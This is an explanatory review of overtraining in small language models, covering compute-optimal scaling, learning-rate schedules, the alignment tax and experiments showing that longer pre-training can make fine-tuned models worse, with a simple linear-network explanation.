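# Overtraining, Knowledge Saturation and the Fragility of Small Language Models under Post-Training

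## Overtrained small models, post-training and the alignment tax

Overtraining means training a language model on far more text than would make the best use of the computing power spent. An overtrained model usually keeps getting better at predicting new text, unlike an overfitted one, which memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Developers overtrain small models on purpose because a small model costs less to run. Since late 2024, however, experiments have suggested that the longer a model is trained, the more later changes can harm it. Those changes include post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Researchers call the ability a model loses in post-training the alignment tax. Small models seem to lose more than large ones, but it is unclear whether this is because of their size or the length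 of their training.

### Parameters, tokens and the ratio of 20

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. An optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeating this process over billions or trillions of tokens produces a base model.

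Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget can pay for a larger model or for more tokens, but not both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the best split. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final loss with a simple formula:

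L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Minimising L while holding the compute budget, 6ND, constant gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are about equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with exponents near 0.35, B must be about 2.85 times A for D/N to equal 20.

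Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of academic subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

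Loss rises slowly, though, as the ratio of training tokens to parameters moves away from the compute-optimal value. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) gives a curve fitted to the Chinchilla results, in which training at τ tokens per parameter raises the loss, at equal compute, by a fraction 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))². At 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the recommended ratio, the increase is about 3%.

### Why developers go past it

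The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training compute but ignores the compute needed to use the model. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who expect many requests therefore use extra training compute to get a smaller model. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.2 × 10²³ training operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for that larger model, but generating each token would have taken nearly ten times as many operations.

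*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, April 2026) added another argument for overtraining. Many systems now draw several answers to the same question. If a model is right with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one try succeeds about 65% of the time in ten. Those tries take about 2Nk FLOPs per token, where N is the number of parameters, so halving the model's size doubles the number of tries possible with the same compute. When Roberts, Cho and colleagues optimised model size, training tokens and number of tries together, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters rose far above 20.

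They checked this on real models, all below 1 billion parameters. With equal compute for training and for answering, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, while the best model from the compute-optimal set, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. The stated compute budgets imply that the small model saw about 3,100 tokens per parameter in training and had 27 attempts, while the large one saw about 21 tokens per parameter and had two attempts. The overtrained models also won on the other seven tasks, although several of those scores were in the low single digits. The measure counts a success if any attempt is right, so it is useful only where something can pick out the right answer with little compute. The result held after fine-tuning, but the best ratio moved somewhat back towards 20 tokens per parameter, an early sign of the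 problem with overtrained models.

Practice had already changed a lot before anyone made this argument. The table's token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, and the developers' announcements in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* (March 2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
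| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 3,700 | 187 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 4,000 |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. Roberts and colleagues list Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but it was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended ratio.

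These cases are not unusual. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collected 257 base models whose developers state both parameter count and training tokens. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

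### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. Developers nearly always vary it during a training run. A short warmup raises it from near zero to its peak, so that the erratic first steps do no lasting harm. Towards the end of the run it falls, so that the weights can settle near a low point of the loss instead of bouncing around it. This final fall is called learning-rate decay, annealing or cooldown.

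In a cosine schedule the rate starts to fall as soon as the warmup ends, along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the step, T the planned length of the run, and η_min often a tenth of the peak η_max. The developer has to choose T in advance. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from halfway through is taken while the learning rate is still high, so its loss is worse than that of a run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error in a 2020 study by Kaplan and others to this effect. That study had given all its runs the same schedule, which made short training look worse than it was and led to the advice to build very large models. Comparing checkpoints from a single cosine run as if only the number of tokens differed repeats the mistake.

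A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 this way, with 2,000 warmup steps, a long phase at a constant 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a linear decay to zero over the last 10% of steps. Because the constant phase has no fixed length, researchers can branch off at several points and decay each branch separately. Huang and colleagues did this to get models with different token budgets from one main run. In a controlled experiment, researchers can then separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of the decay. This is harder with released models, because the data mix often changes at the same time as the decay. SmolLM3's final stage, for example, raised the share of code from 15% to 24% and of mathematics from 10% to 13%.

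### Post-training and quantization

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training covers everything done to close that gap.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts and answers, usually with the same next-token loss computed only on the answers. It is much shorter than pre-training. For example, SmolLM3's SFT made four passes over 1.8 billion tokens, or about 8 billion tokens in all, less than a thousandth of its pre-training total.

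Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common simple method, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the weights do not drift too far. For SmolLM3's reasoning mode, Hugging Face took the better answers from Qwen3-32B and the worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B.

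In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the optimizer makes high-scoring ones more likely. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* (June 2026) applies SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, to a model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi.

Post-training quantization stores a trained model's weights in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of 16, without any further training. This shrinks a model of 3 billion parameters from about 6 gigabytes to about 1.5. With 4 bits, the weights in each group can take only 16 possible values, so nearly every weight changes slightly when it is rounded. Quantization is therefore discussed here alongside fine-tuning, which also moves weights away from their pre-trained values, but in a direction set by new data.

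### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Forgetting is what a model loses during fine-tuning. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure it as the rise in loss on held-out pre-training text. Other experiments use the fall in general benchmark scores. Both measures will be low for a model that has barely learned the new task. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune each model at many learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and compare forgetting between models that have learned the new task equally well.

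The alignment tax is the capability a model loses through the post-training that aligns it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the base model's score on a general set of tests minus the aligned model's score on the same set. In an invented example, a base model scores 62, 48 and 40 on three tests, an average of 50. After alignment it scores 61, 47 and 33, an average of 47. The tax is 3 points, or 6% of the original score, and most of it comes from the third test.

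Real cases can be more lopsided than that. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied preference training to Qwen3.5-4B and measured its accuracy on three structured tasks built on financial filings. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 points on a task in the JSON data format and 30 points on a routing task. This was one model and three narrow tasks, but with losses this uneven, a single average looks like a poor summary.

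The unit of measurement also matters, especially when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a large model's score falls from 80 to 76 and a small model's falls from 40 to 37. The large model has lost more points (4 against 3), but the small one has lost a larger share of its original score (7.5% against 5%). If the test has four options per question, random guessing scores 25, so the small model has lost 20% of its margin over chance and the large one about 7%. Anyone who claims that small models lose more should therefore specify which of these measures they are using.

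The loss is not always real or permanent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning the aligned model does better. SmolLM3, for example, did worse on tests with very long inputs after preference training. Hugging Face traced the drop to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, noted that the preference data also lacked very long examples, and recovered the base model's score by averaging in the weights of an older checkpoint. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the whole loss look like an effect of alignment.

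### Size and tokens per parameter move together

Developers commonly train every model in a family on the same amount of text, so the smallest models get the most tokens per parameter and are the most overtrained. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), all the dense Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1,125 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The Pythia models, an older family built for research, were all trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter at 160 million parameters and 25 at 12 billion. Liquid AI trained *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base* and its 350-million-parameter sibling on the same 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter for the smaller model and about 23,900 for the larger.

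When every model in a family is trained on the same number of tokens D, the ratio D/N depends only on the parameter count N. If the smallest model then loses most in post-training, the result fits "small models are fragile" and "overtrained models are fragile" equally well, and no statistical adjustment within the family can separate the two explanations. Separating them requires training one size on different numbers of tokens, or several sizes at the same ratio. Watts and colleagues include a comparison of several sizes at the same ratio, with models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters trained on about 800 tokens per parameter. A third possible cause is how full a model is, meaning how close its stored information comes to the most it can hold. Fullness tends to vary with both size and D/N, because a smaller model has fewer parameters in which to store the same text.

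There is reason to take the length of training seriously: Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported cases of what they call catastrophic overtraining, where more pre-training improves the base model but leaves it worse after fine-tuning. The proposed causes of fragility are these:

- A small model may simply have too few parameters to take on new behaviour without disturbing what is already there.
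- Long pre-training may leave the weights at a sharp point of the loss, where even a small shift in them raises it a lot.
- Learning-rate decay may produce that sharpness, in which case the number of tokens matters less than how the run ends.
- A model close to its knowledge capacity may have to overwrite facts in order to store anything new.
- A network may lose plasticity, the ability to learn new data, so that fine-tuning has to move its weights further to get the same result.

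## Experiments in which longer pre-training worsened the fine-tuned model

The main evidence that a language model can be trained for too long comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, which Springer and colleagues published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of large models that other groups had trained, and they also trained much smaller models themselves so that they could control the learning rate.

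### Fine-tuning released checkpoints

Springer and colleagues needed models with public intermediate checkpoints, which most developers do not release. They chose OLMo-1B, with 1 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber, with 7 billion each. They used six checkpoints of each model. For OLMo-1B, these ranged from 41 billion to 3.09 trillion pre-training tokens.

They fine-tuned every checkpoint on three kinds of data. Anthropic-HH holds about 180,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The models trained only on the preferred responses, so this was ordinary SFT. They drew 200,000 examples from TULU, a mixture of instructions and responses. LLaVA connects a language model to an image model, first by training a small adapter between the two and then by training the language model to follow instructions about pictures.

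Springer and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on the skill that the fine-tuning targeted and on general ability. For the instruction data, the target test was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct) picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. The comparison responses usually come from GPT-4, but the judge would prefer these models' responses so rarely that differences between them would be hard to see. They therefore used responses from a model with the same architecture and fine-tuning data, so scores are comparable within one graph but not across graphs. The general tests included science questions (ARC), physical common sense (PIQA) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates on the instruction data, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and kept the one with the best score on the target skill.

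In experiments by Springer and colleagues, the OLMo-1B base model kept improving until its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, that checkpoint scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC than the one at 2.3 trillion. It performed roughly as well as the checkpoint from halfway through pre-training, at 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining and also report it after fine-tuning on TULU.

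The choice of learning rate might explain the fall on ARC, because the rate that gives the best AlpacaEval score may be high enough to damage general ability. It explains the fall on AlpacaEval less well, because the rate was chosen to maximise that score. But the grid of rates was coarse, with nothing between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a longer-trained model that needed a rate in that gap would have been at a disadvantage.

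In the LLaVA results, the score on picture questions kept rising with more pre-training, while the score on PIQA fell. The gap between the base model and the fine-tuned model widened on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to). The same checkpoint can therefore be overtrained for one purpose but not for another.

### No fall at 7 billion parameters

Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less susceptible, but these had also seen far fewer tokens for their size than the smaller ones.

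| Model | Last checkpoint tested | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3.1 trillion tokens | about 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.9 trillion tokens | about 560 |
| LLM360-Amber | 1.3 trillion tokens | about 190 |

OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning was still improving when pre-training reached about 2,350 tokens per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 16.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio, more than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama-3-8B. It is therefore unclear from the result at 7 billion parameters whether the model's size protected it or its pre-training was too short to do harm. Springer and colleagues leave open whether the performance of these models would fall with more pre-training tokens.

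### Adding random noise to the weights

Another weakness of the public checkpoints, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge, is that each model's checkpoints come from a single run, so the learning rate changes along with the token budget. To avoid this, they trained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on C4, a collection of web text. Each size had six token budgets, from 4 billion to 128 billion, and each budget had its own run, in which the learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to zero. For the 30-million-parameter model, which supplies most of the reported results, the budgets range from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

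They measured damage by perplexity on held-out C4 text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

Their simplest change to a model was to add random noise to its weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the trained weights, γ is the strength of the noise, and Σ describes how widely the weights in each layer varied before training. Scaling the noise by Σ keeps it in proportion from layer to layer and the same at every token budget. The noise does not teach the model a new task, so the damage it does cannot come from new learning conflicting with old.

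The longer a model had been pre-trained, the more noise of a given strength raised its perplexity. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Longer pre-training also improves the base model, so the model with noise added ends up worse only if the damage grows faster than the base model improves. The made-up numbers below assume that medium noise does five times as much damage as weak noise, and that strong noise does five times as much as medium noise.

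| Pre-training tokens | Base perplexity | After weak noise | After medium noise | After strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 40 | 40.2 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 36 | 36.4 | 38 | 46 |
| 64 billion | 34 | 35.0 | 39 | 59 |
| 128 billion | 33 | 34.6 | 41 | 73 |

With medium noise, perplexity first falls and then rises, the same U-shaped curve that Springer and colleagues found in their real models. They call the budget at the bottom of the U the inflection point. (In calculus, the term instead means the point where a curve changes the direction in which it bends.) Stronger noise moves the inflection point to a smaller budget, here 16 billion tokens or fewer. With weak noise, the table shows no inflection point, although the damage still grows at every step, from 0.2 to 1.6. An experiment that shows no worsening with longer pre-training may therefore have changed the weights too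 little, or stopped pre-training too soon, to reach the inflection point.

### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, so it may not affect a model the way noise does. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same small models on ten datasets. Eight were classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a sample of Python code, both of which they treated as text to predict.

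They first held the learning rate fixed, as a stand-in for the strength of the change. To check this stand-in, they measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's weights. The distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on how long pre-training had lasted. Larger weight changes therefore do not explain why the longer-trained models deteriorated more.

Fine-tuning produced the same pattern as adding noise. At a given learning rate, C4 perplexity rose more in models with more pre-training. Higher learning rates made the rise larger and the inflection point earlier. At high enough rates, longer pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on the fine-tuning task as well.

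### Tuning the learning rate

In practice, developers try several learning rates and keep the one that works best on the target task. If a longer-trained model does best at a lower rate, the smaller steps may offset its greater sensitivity. Springer and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases by how the best rate changes as the token budget grows.

| Best learning rate as pre-training gets longer | Target task, eventually | General text, eventually |
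|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | gets worse | gets worse |
| Falls slowly | may improve | gets worse |
| Falls quickly | improves | improves |

If the best learning rate for fine-tuning stays the same as pre-training gets longer, nothing offsets the model's growing sensitivity, and it does worse on both the target task and what it knew before. If the best rate falls slowly, the steps become small enough to help the target task but not to protect what the model already knew, so a developer who checks only the target task will see steady progress and miss the loss. If it falls quickly, longer pre-training remains worthwhile on both measures.

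Fine-tuning with a learning rate below the best one delays the inflection point for general text, but the model learns the target task less well. Springer and colleagues proved that the same trade-off occurs in a simplified linear network.

The measured results only partly fit the three schematic cases. The following results are for the 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, with the learning rate chosen from 27 values.

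| Fine-tuning task | Target perplexity eventually worsens | C4 perplexity eventually worsens |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | yes | yes |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | no | yes |
| StarCoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| MR (film reviews) | no | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |
| SIQA (social situations) | no | no |

With longer pre-training, performance on general text got worse for four of the six tasks, and performance on the target task got worse for two. TREC fits none of the three cases because performance on the task itself got worse while performance on general text did not. Changes in the best learning rate therefore cannot be the only factor. For SIQA, neither measure got worse, even at more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

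### How much rests on OLMo-1B

The small models provide good evidence for progressive sensitivity. Each token budget had its own training run, so a fluke in one run could not produce a steady rise across all six. But these models are far smaller than any useful assistant, and for models of practical size Springer and colleagues rely mainly on OLMo-1B.

The evidence from OLMo-1B is thin, because only the last of the six checkpoints shows the fall. Springer and colleagues put the onset at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they tested nothing between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion, so the fall could begin anywhere in that gap or slightly before it. They repeated the fine-tuning three times, which measures variation between fine-tuning runs but not between pre-training runs. Because the effect is only 2% to 3%, a second OLMo-1B pre-trained from a different random start might not show it.

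The falling learning rate could also have biased the result in either direction. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) objects that checkpoints with incomplete learning-rate decay may perform below their potential. But that would make the earlier checkpoints look worse than they should, which would hide a decline in performance with longer pre-training rather than create one.

Learning-rate decay may also make a model easier to damage, which would lower its score after fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 1-billion-parameter models with different schedules and searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each. The model trained without decay had the highest pre-training loss, but after fine-tuning it averaged 1 point higher than the models with cosine decay across three tests, including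 AlpacaEval. The schedule alone made a difference of the same order as the one Springer and colleagues found between checkpoints, so some of the fall in OLMo-1B could come from the learning rate rather than the extra 700 billion tokens.

A better base model can also turn into a worse fine-tuned one without overtraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, and found that some models with lower pre-training loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. This happened both at 140 tokens per parameter and at 20, the compute-optimal ratio. To count as evidence of overtraining, a reversal like this has to appear when only the number of tokens changes.

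### Tests with complete training runs

Watts and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original study, provide the closest replication. They used different web text from the original study and trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They also deal better with the choice of learning rate, because they compare forgetting between models that have learned the new task equally well.

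With the standard optimizer, the 60-million-parameter models at first forgot less as pre-training improved them. Once their pre-training loss fell to around 3.43, the trend reversed on code, music and mathematics data, and further pre-training produced a worse model at the same level of learning. The reversal therefore does not depend on choosing an aggressive learning rate to suit the target task. The largest pre-training budget was 3,200 tokens per parameter, but these are still very small models from an overlapping team.

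Qi and colleagues ran a more independent test on models with 1 billion parameters. They trained each model in a full run with complete learning-rate decay, using between 20 and 320 billion tokens. They then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, before applying SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent after all stages. The other tasks cover code, logic, tables and common sense.

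| Pre-training tokens | Mathematics, one answer | Other tasks, one answer | Other tasks, majority of 16 answers | Other tasks, any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 17.5 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 20.1 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 62.6 |

Doubling pre-training from 160 to 320 billion tokens lowered two of the three scores on tasks other than mathematics by about 2 points each. The single-answer score did not fall, and mathematics improved. Qi and colleagues describe this mainly as diminishing returns, with degradation on some tasks, which seems fair. If the declines are real, they begin between 160 and 320 tokens per parameter, far earlier than in OLMo-1B. The extra stage of mathematics training could explain this, because it changes the model much more than ordinary SFT does, and a larger change should make the inflection point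 come earlier. But the drops are small enough that they could also be due to chance.

### Tests on other released models

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) repeated the checkpoint experiment on other open models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned successive pre-training checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH and measured how far average accuracy fell on six general tests. At high fine-tuning learning rates, accuracy fell more for later checkpoints. Fine-tuning on a newer version of the TULU data gave similar results.

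SmolLM3-3B was the most informative case because its learning rate fell only at the end of pre-training. Forgetting jumped exactly when the learning rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. This change stayed constant through the long phase when the learning rate was stable, then surged. They conclude that learning-rate decay drives the effect, rather than the number of tokens alone, though they say their evidence is correlational.

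This makes it harder to attribute the OLMo-1B result to the number of training tokens. It does not explain the small-model experiments, in which every run ended at a learning rate of zero and sensitivity still grew with the token budget. Even those experiments don't fully separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate, because a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

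*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes branches from one pre-training run of an OLMo-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each branch gets the same learning-rate decay over 5 billion tokens, followed by SFT on mathematics and reinforcement learning. Adding tests of general ability before and after fine-tuning to this design would show how much of the fall in OLMo-1B's performance comes from the longer pre-training itself.

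*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measured a related kind of fragility by making small disturbances to a model during fine-tuning and comparing how far apart the disturbed and undisturbed versions ended up. Longer pre-training made small vision models more stable. It did not consistently do so for MultiBERT, an older kind of language model, and it sometimes made decoder-only models, the kind behind today's assistants, less stable. However, MultiBERT had gone through its training text about 100 times, so its instability might come from repetition rather than the amount of training.

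### When an overtrained model is still the better choice

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models for six passes over each of three question-answering datasets. The overtrained models beat the compute-optimal ones on all three, which looks at first like a failure to replicate. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8%, while the best compute-optimal model, with 347 million, scored 57.6%.

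Roberts and colleagues gave the small models more attempts than the large ones and scored them all only on the task they had just learned, whereas Springer and colleagues compared models of the same size and also measured what each had lost on other tasks. A small model can therefore be past its inflection point for general ability and still be the best use of a fixed budget for one task. Roberts and colleagues also used a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is fairly low by the standards of the other experiments and so less likely to expose fragility.

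### Results above 7 billion parameters

None of these experiments shows that more pre-training worsens a fine-tuned model with more than 1 billion parameters. Later checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 forgot more, but a model can forget more and still end up better, as the weak-noise column above illustrates. Yano and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters, and the one without learning-rate decay again scored highest after SFT, 1.1 points above the next best. This suggests that a better base model can become a worse fine-tuned one at that size too. But they compared learning-rate schedules, so the result does not show whether more tokens would have the same effect.

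## Why sensitivity grows: learned features, curvature and learning-rate decay

Changing a model's weights by a fixed amount does more harm the longer the model was pre-trained. Since the size of the change is the same, the difference must come from the weights that pre-training produced. Researchers usually describe this difference by how sharply the loss curves around those weights.

### Forgetting as distance and curvature

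Think of the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for every weight. Pre-training ends near the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost level. Fine-tuning, quantization or noise then shifts the weights by some amount Δ, and the pre-training loss rises because the valley floor curves upwards. For small shifts, a Taylor expansion gives the rise:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

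Here ∇L is the slope of the loss, which is close to zero after long training, so the middle term drops out. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. Writing κ for the curvature along Δ, that is ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², leaves a short formula:

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 20. The loss rises by ½ × 0.1² × 20 = 0.1, which makes perplexity about 11% higher. If longer pre-training has doubled the curvature to 40, the same move raises the loss by 0.2 and perplexity by about 22%. Doubling the distance has a larger effect than doubling the curvature because the loss increase depends on the square of the distance. At a curvature of 20, moving 0.2 instead of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.4.

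The curvature differs from one direction to another, so the damage from a change to the weights depends on the directions in which it moves them. Random noise spreads over all directions, so its damage depends on the average curvature. The damage from fine-tuning depends on the curvature along the path the weights take. Sharpness in the strict sense is the largest curvature in any direction. These three measures can rise together, but they don't have to.

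### Testing the formula on small models

Watts and colleagues checked the formula on their 60-million-parameter models, which they had pre-trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code at many learning rates. For each run, they used the formula to predict the loss from the actual change in the weights, then compared the prediction with the measured loss.

The formula usually overestimated the loss. Its prediction was close for models with short pre-training and for low fine-tuning learning rates, and the overestimate grew as either increased. The formula therefore works as a rough upper bound. The overestimate means that the loss rises less steeply far from the minimum than the curvature at the minimum suggests. Because the fit is worst for the longest-trained models, whose sensitivity most needs explaining, the formula accounts for the direction of the trend better than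 for its size.

Watts and colleagues also measured curvature along the fine-tuning direction, using the same fine-tuning learning rate for every model, and found that the curvature rose with the number of pre-training tokens. Springer and colleagues had found that the distance the weights move during fine-tuning hardly depends on the length of pre-training, so curvature is the more likely reason forgetting grows. Watts and colleagues point out, however, that the fine-tuning direction itself depends on the base model. The measured curvature therefore depends on both the base model and the fine-tuning run, and a different fine-tuning task could give a different trend.

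### A network that learns its strongest features first

Curvature describes the fragility but does not explain why it would grow with longer training. Springer and colleagues work out one possible cause in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using a network simple enough to solve with algebra.

The network turns a list of d numbers into another list of d numbers by multiplying it by two weight matrices in turn. It is pre-trained to match a fixed target matrix. This matrix splits into d independent parts, which Springer and colleagues call the features of the task, and each part has its own strength, or singular value. Earlier theoretical work showed that a network of this kind, starting from tiny weights, learns the features one at a time, strongest first. Its loss at any moment is the sum of the squared strengths of the features it has not yet learned, so longer training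 always improves the base model, but by less and less.

Now add random noise of standard deviation g to every weight. To represent a feature of strength s, each of the two layers holds a weight of √s, and the noise in one layer gets multiplied by the weight in the other. A feature that the network has not learned has weights near zero in both layers, so the noise there has almost nothing to multiply. Averaged over the noise, learning a feature has two effects on the loss:

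- It removes an error of s².
- It adds noise damage of 2dg²s.

The net change is s(2dg² − s), so learning the feature improves the noisy network if s is above 2dg² and makes it worse if s is below 2dg².

With d = 100 and g = 0.05, the threshold is 2 × 100 × 0.0025 = 0.5. The table shows a network learning five features with invented strengths.

| Strength of the new feature | Error removed | Noise damage added | Change in the loss with noise |
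|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Learning the last two features still improves the base model but makes the noisy one worse. This produces the U-shaped curve seen in the experiments, with its lowest point after the third feature. Doubling the noise to 0.1 raises the threshold to 2, so learning the features of strength 1.0 and 0.6 would also do harm. In the experiments, stronger noise also moved the inflection point to a smaller token budget. If every feature is stronger than the threshold, there is no inflection point.

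Every feature this network learns adds to the total curvature of the loss, so the network becomes more sensitive just because it has learned more. Springer and colleagues assume infinitely small training steps throughout, with no learning-rate schedule, so learning-rate decay cannot be the cause of the sensitivity here.

### Fine-tuning the linear network

The same network can be fine-tuned towards a second matrix that has the same features but with different strengths. Any feature the network did not learn during pre-training stays at zero. Each learned feature moves independently from its old strength s to its new strength f, which adds (f − s)² to the pre-training loss. Longer pre-training means more learned features and so more of these terms, which is why forgetting grows with the length of pre-training.

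Springer and colleagues prove this assuming that the two tasks are misaligned, in the sense that f is larger than s by more than a fixed factor greater than 1 for every feature after the first.

Catastrophic overtraining requires a stronger condition. The damage from fine-tuning a feature, (f − s)², has to exceed the s² by which learning it reduced the pre-training loss. With positive strengths, that happens only when f is more than twice s. Suppose a late feature has strength 0.4, so learning it reduced the loss by 0.16. If the new task requires a strength of 0.6, fine-tuning adds 0.04 to the pre-training loss, and learning the feature was still worthwhile. If the new task requires a strength of 1.0, fine-tuning adds 0.36, leaving the loss 0.20 higher than if the network had never learned the feature. Springer and colleagues prove that when fine-tuning is unrestrained and the misalignment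 is large enough from some feature onwards, learning each further feature raises the final pre-training loss.

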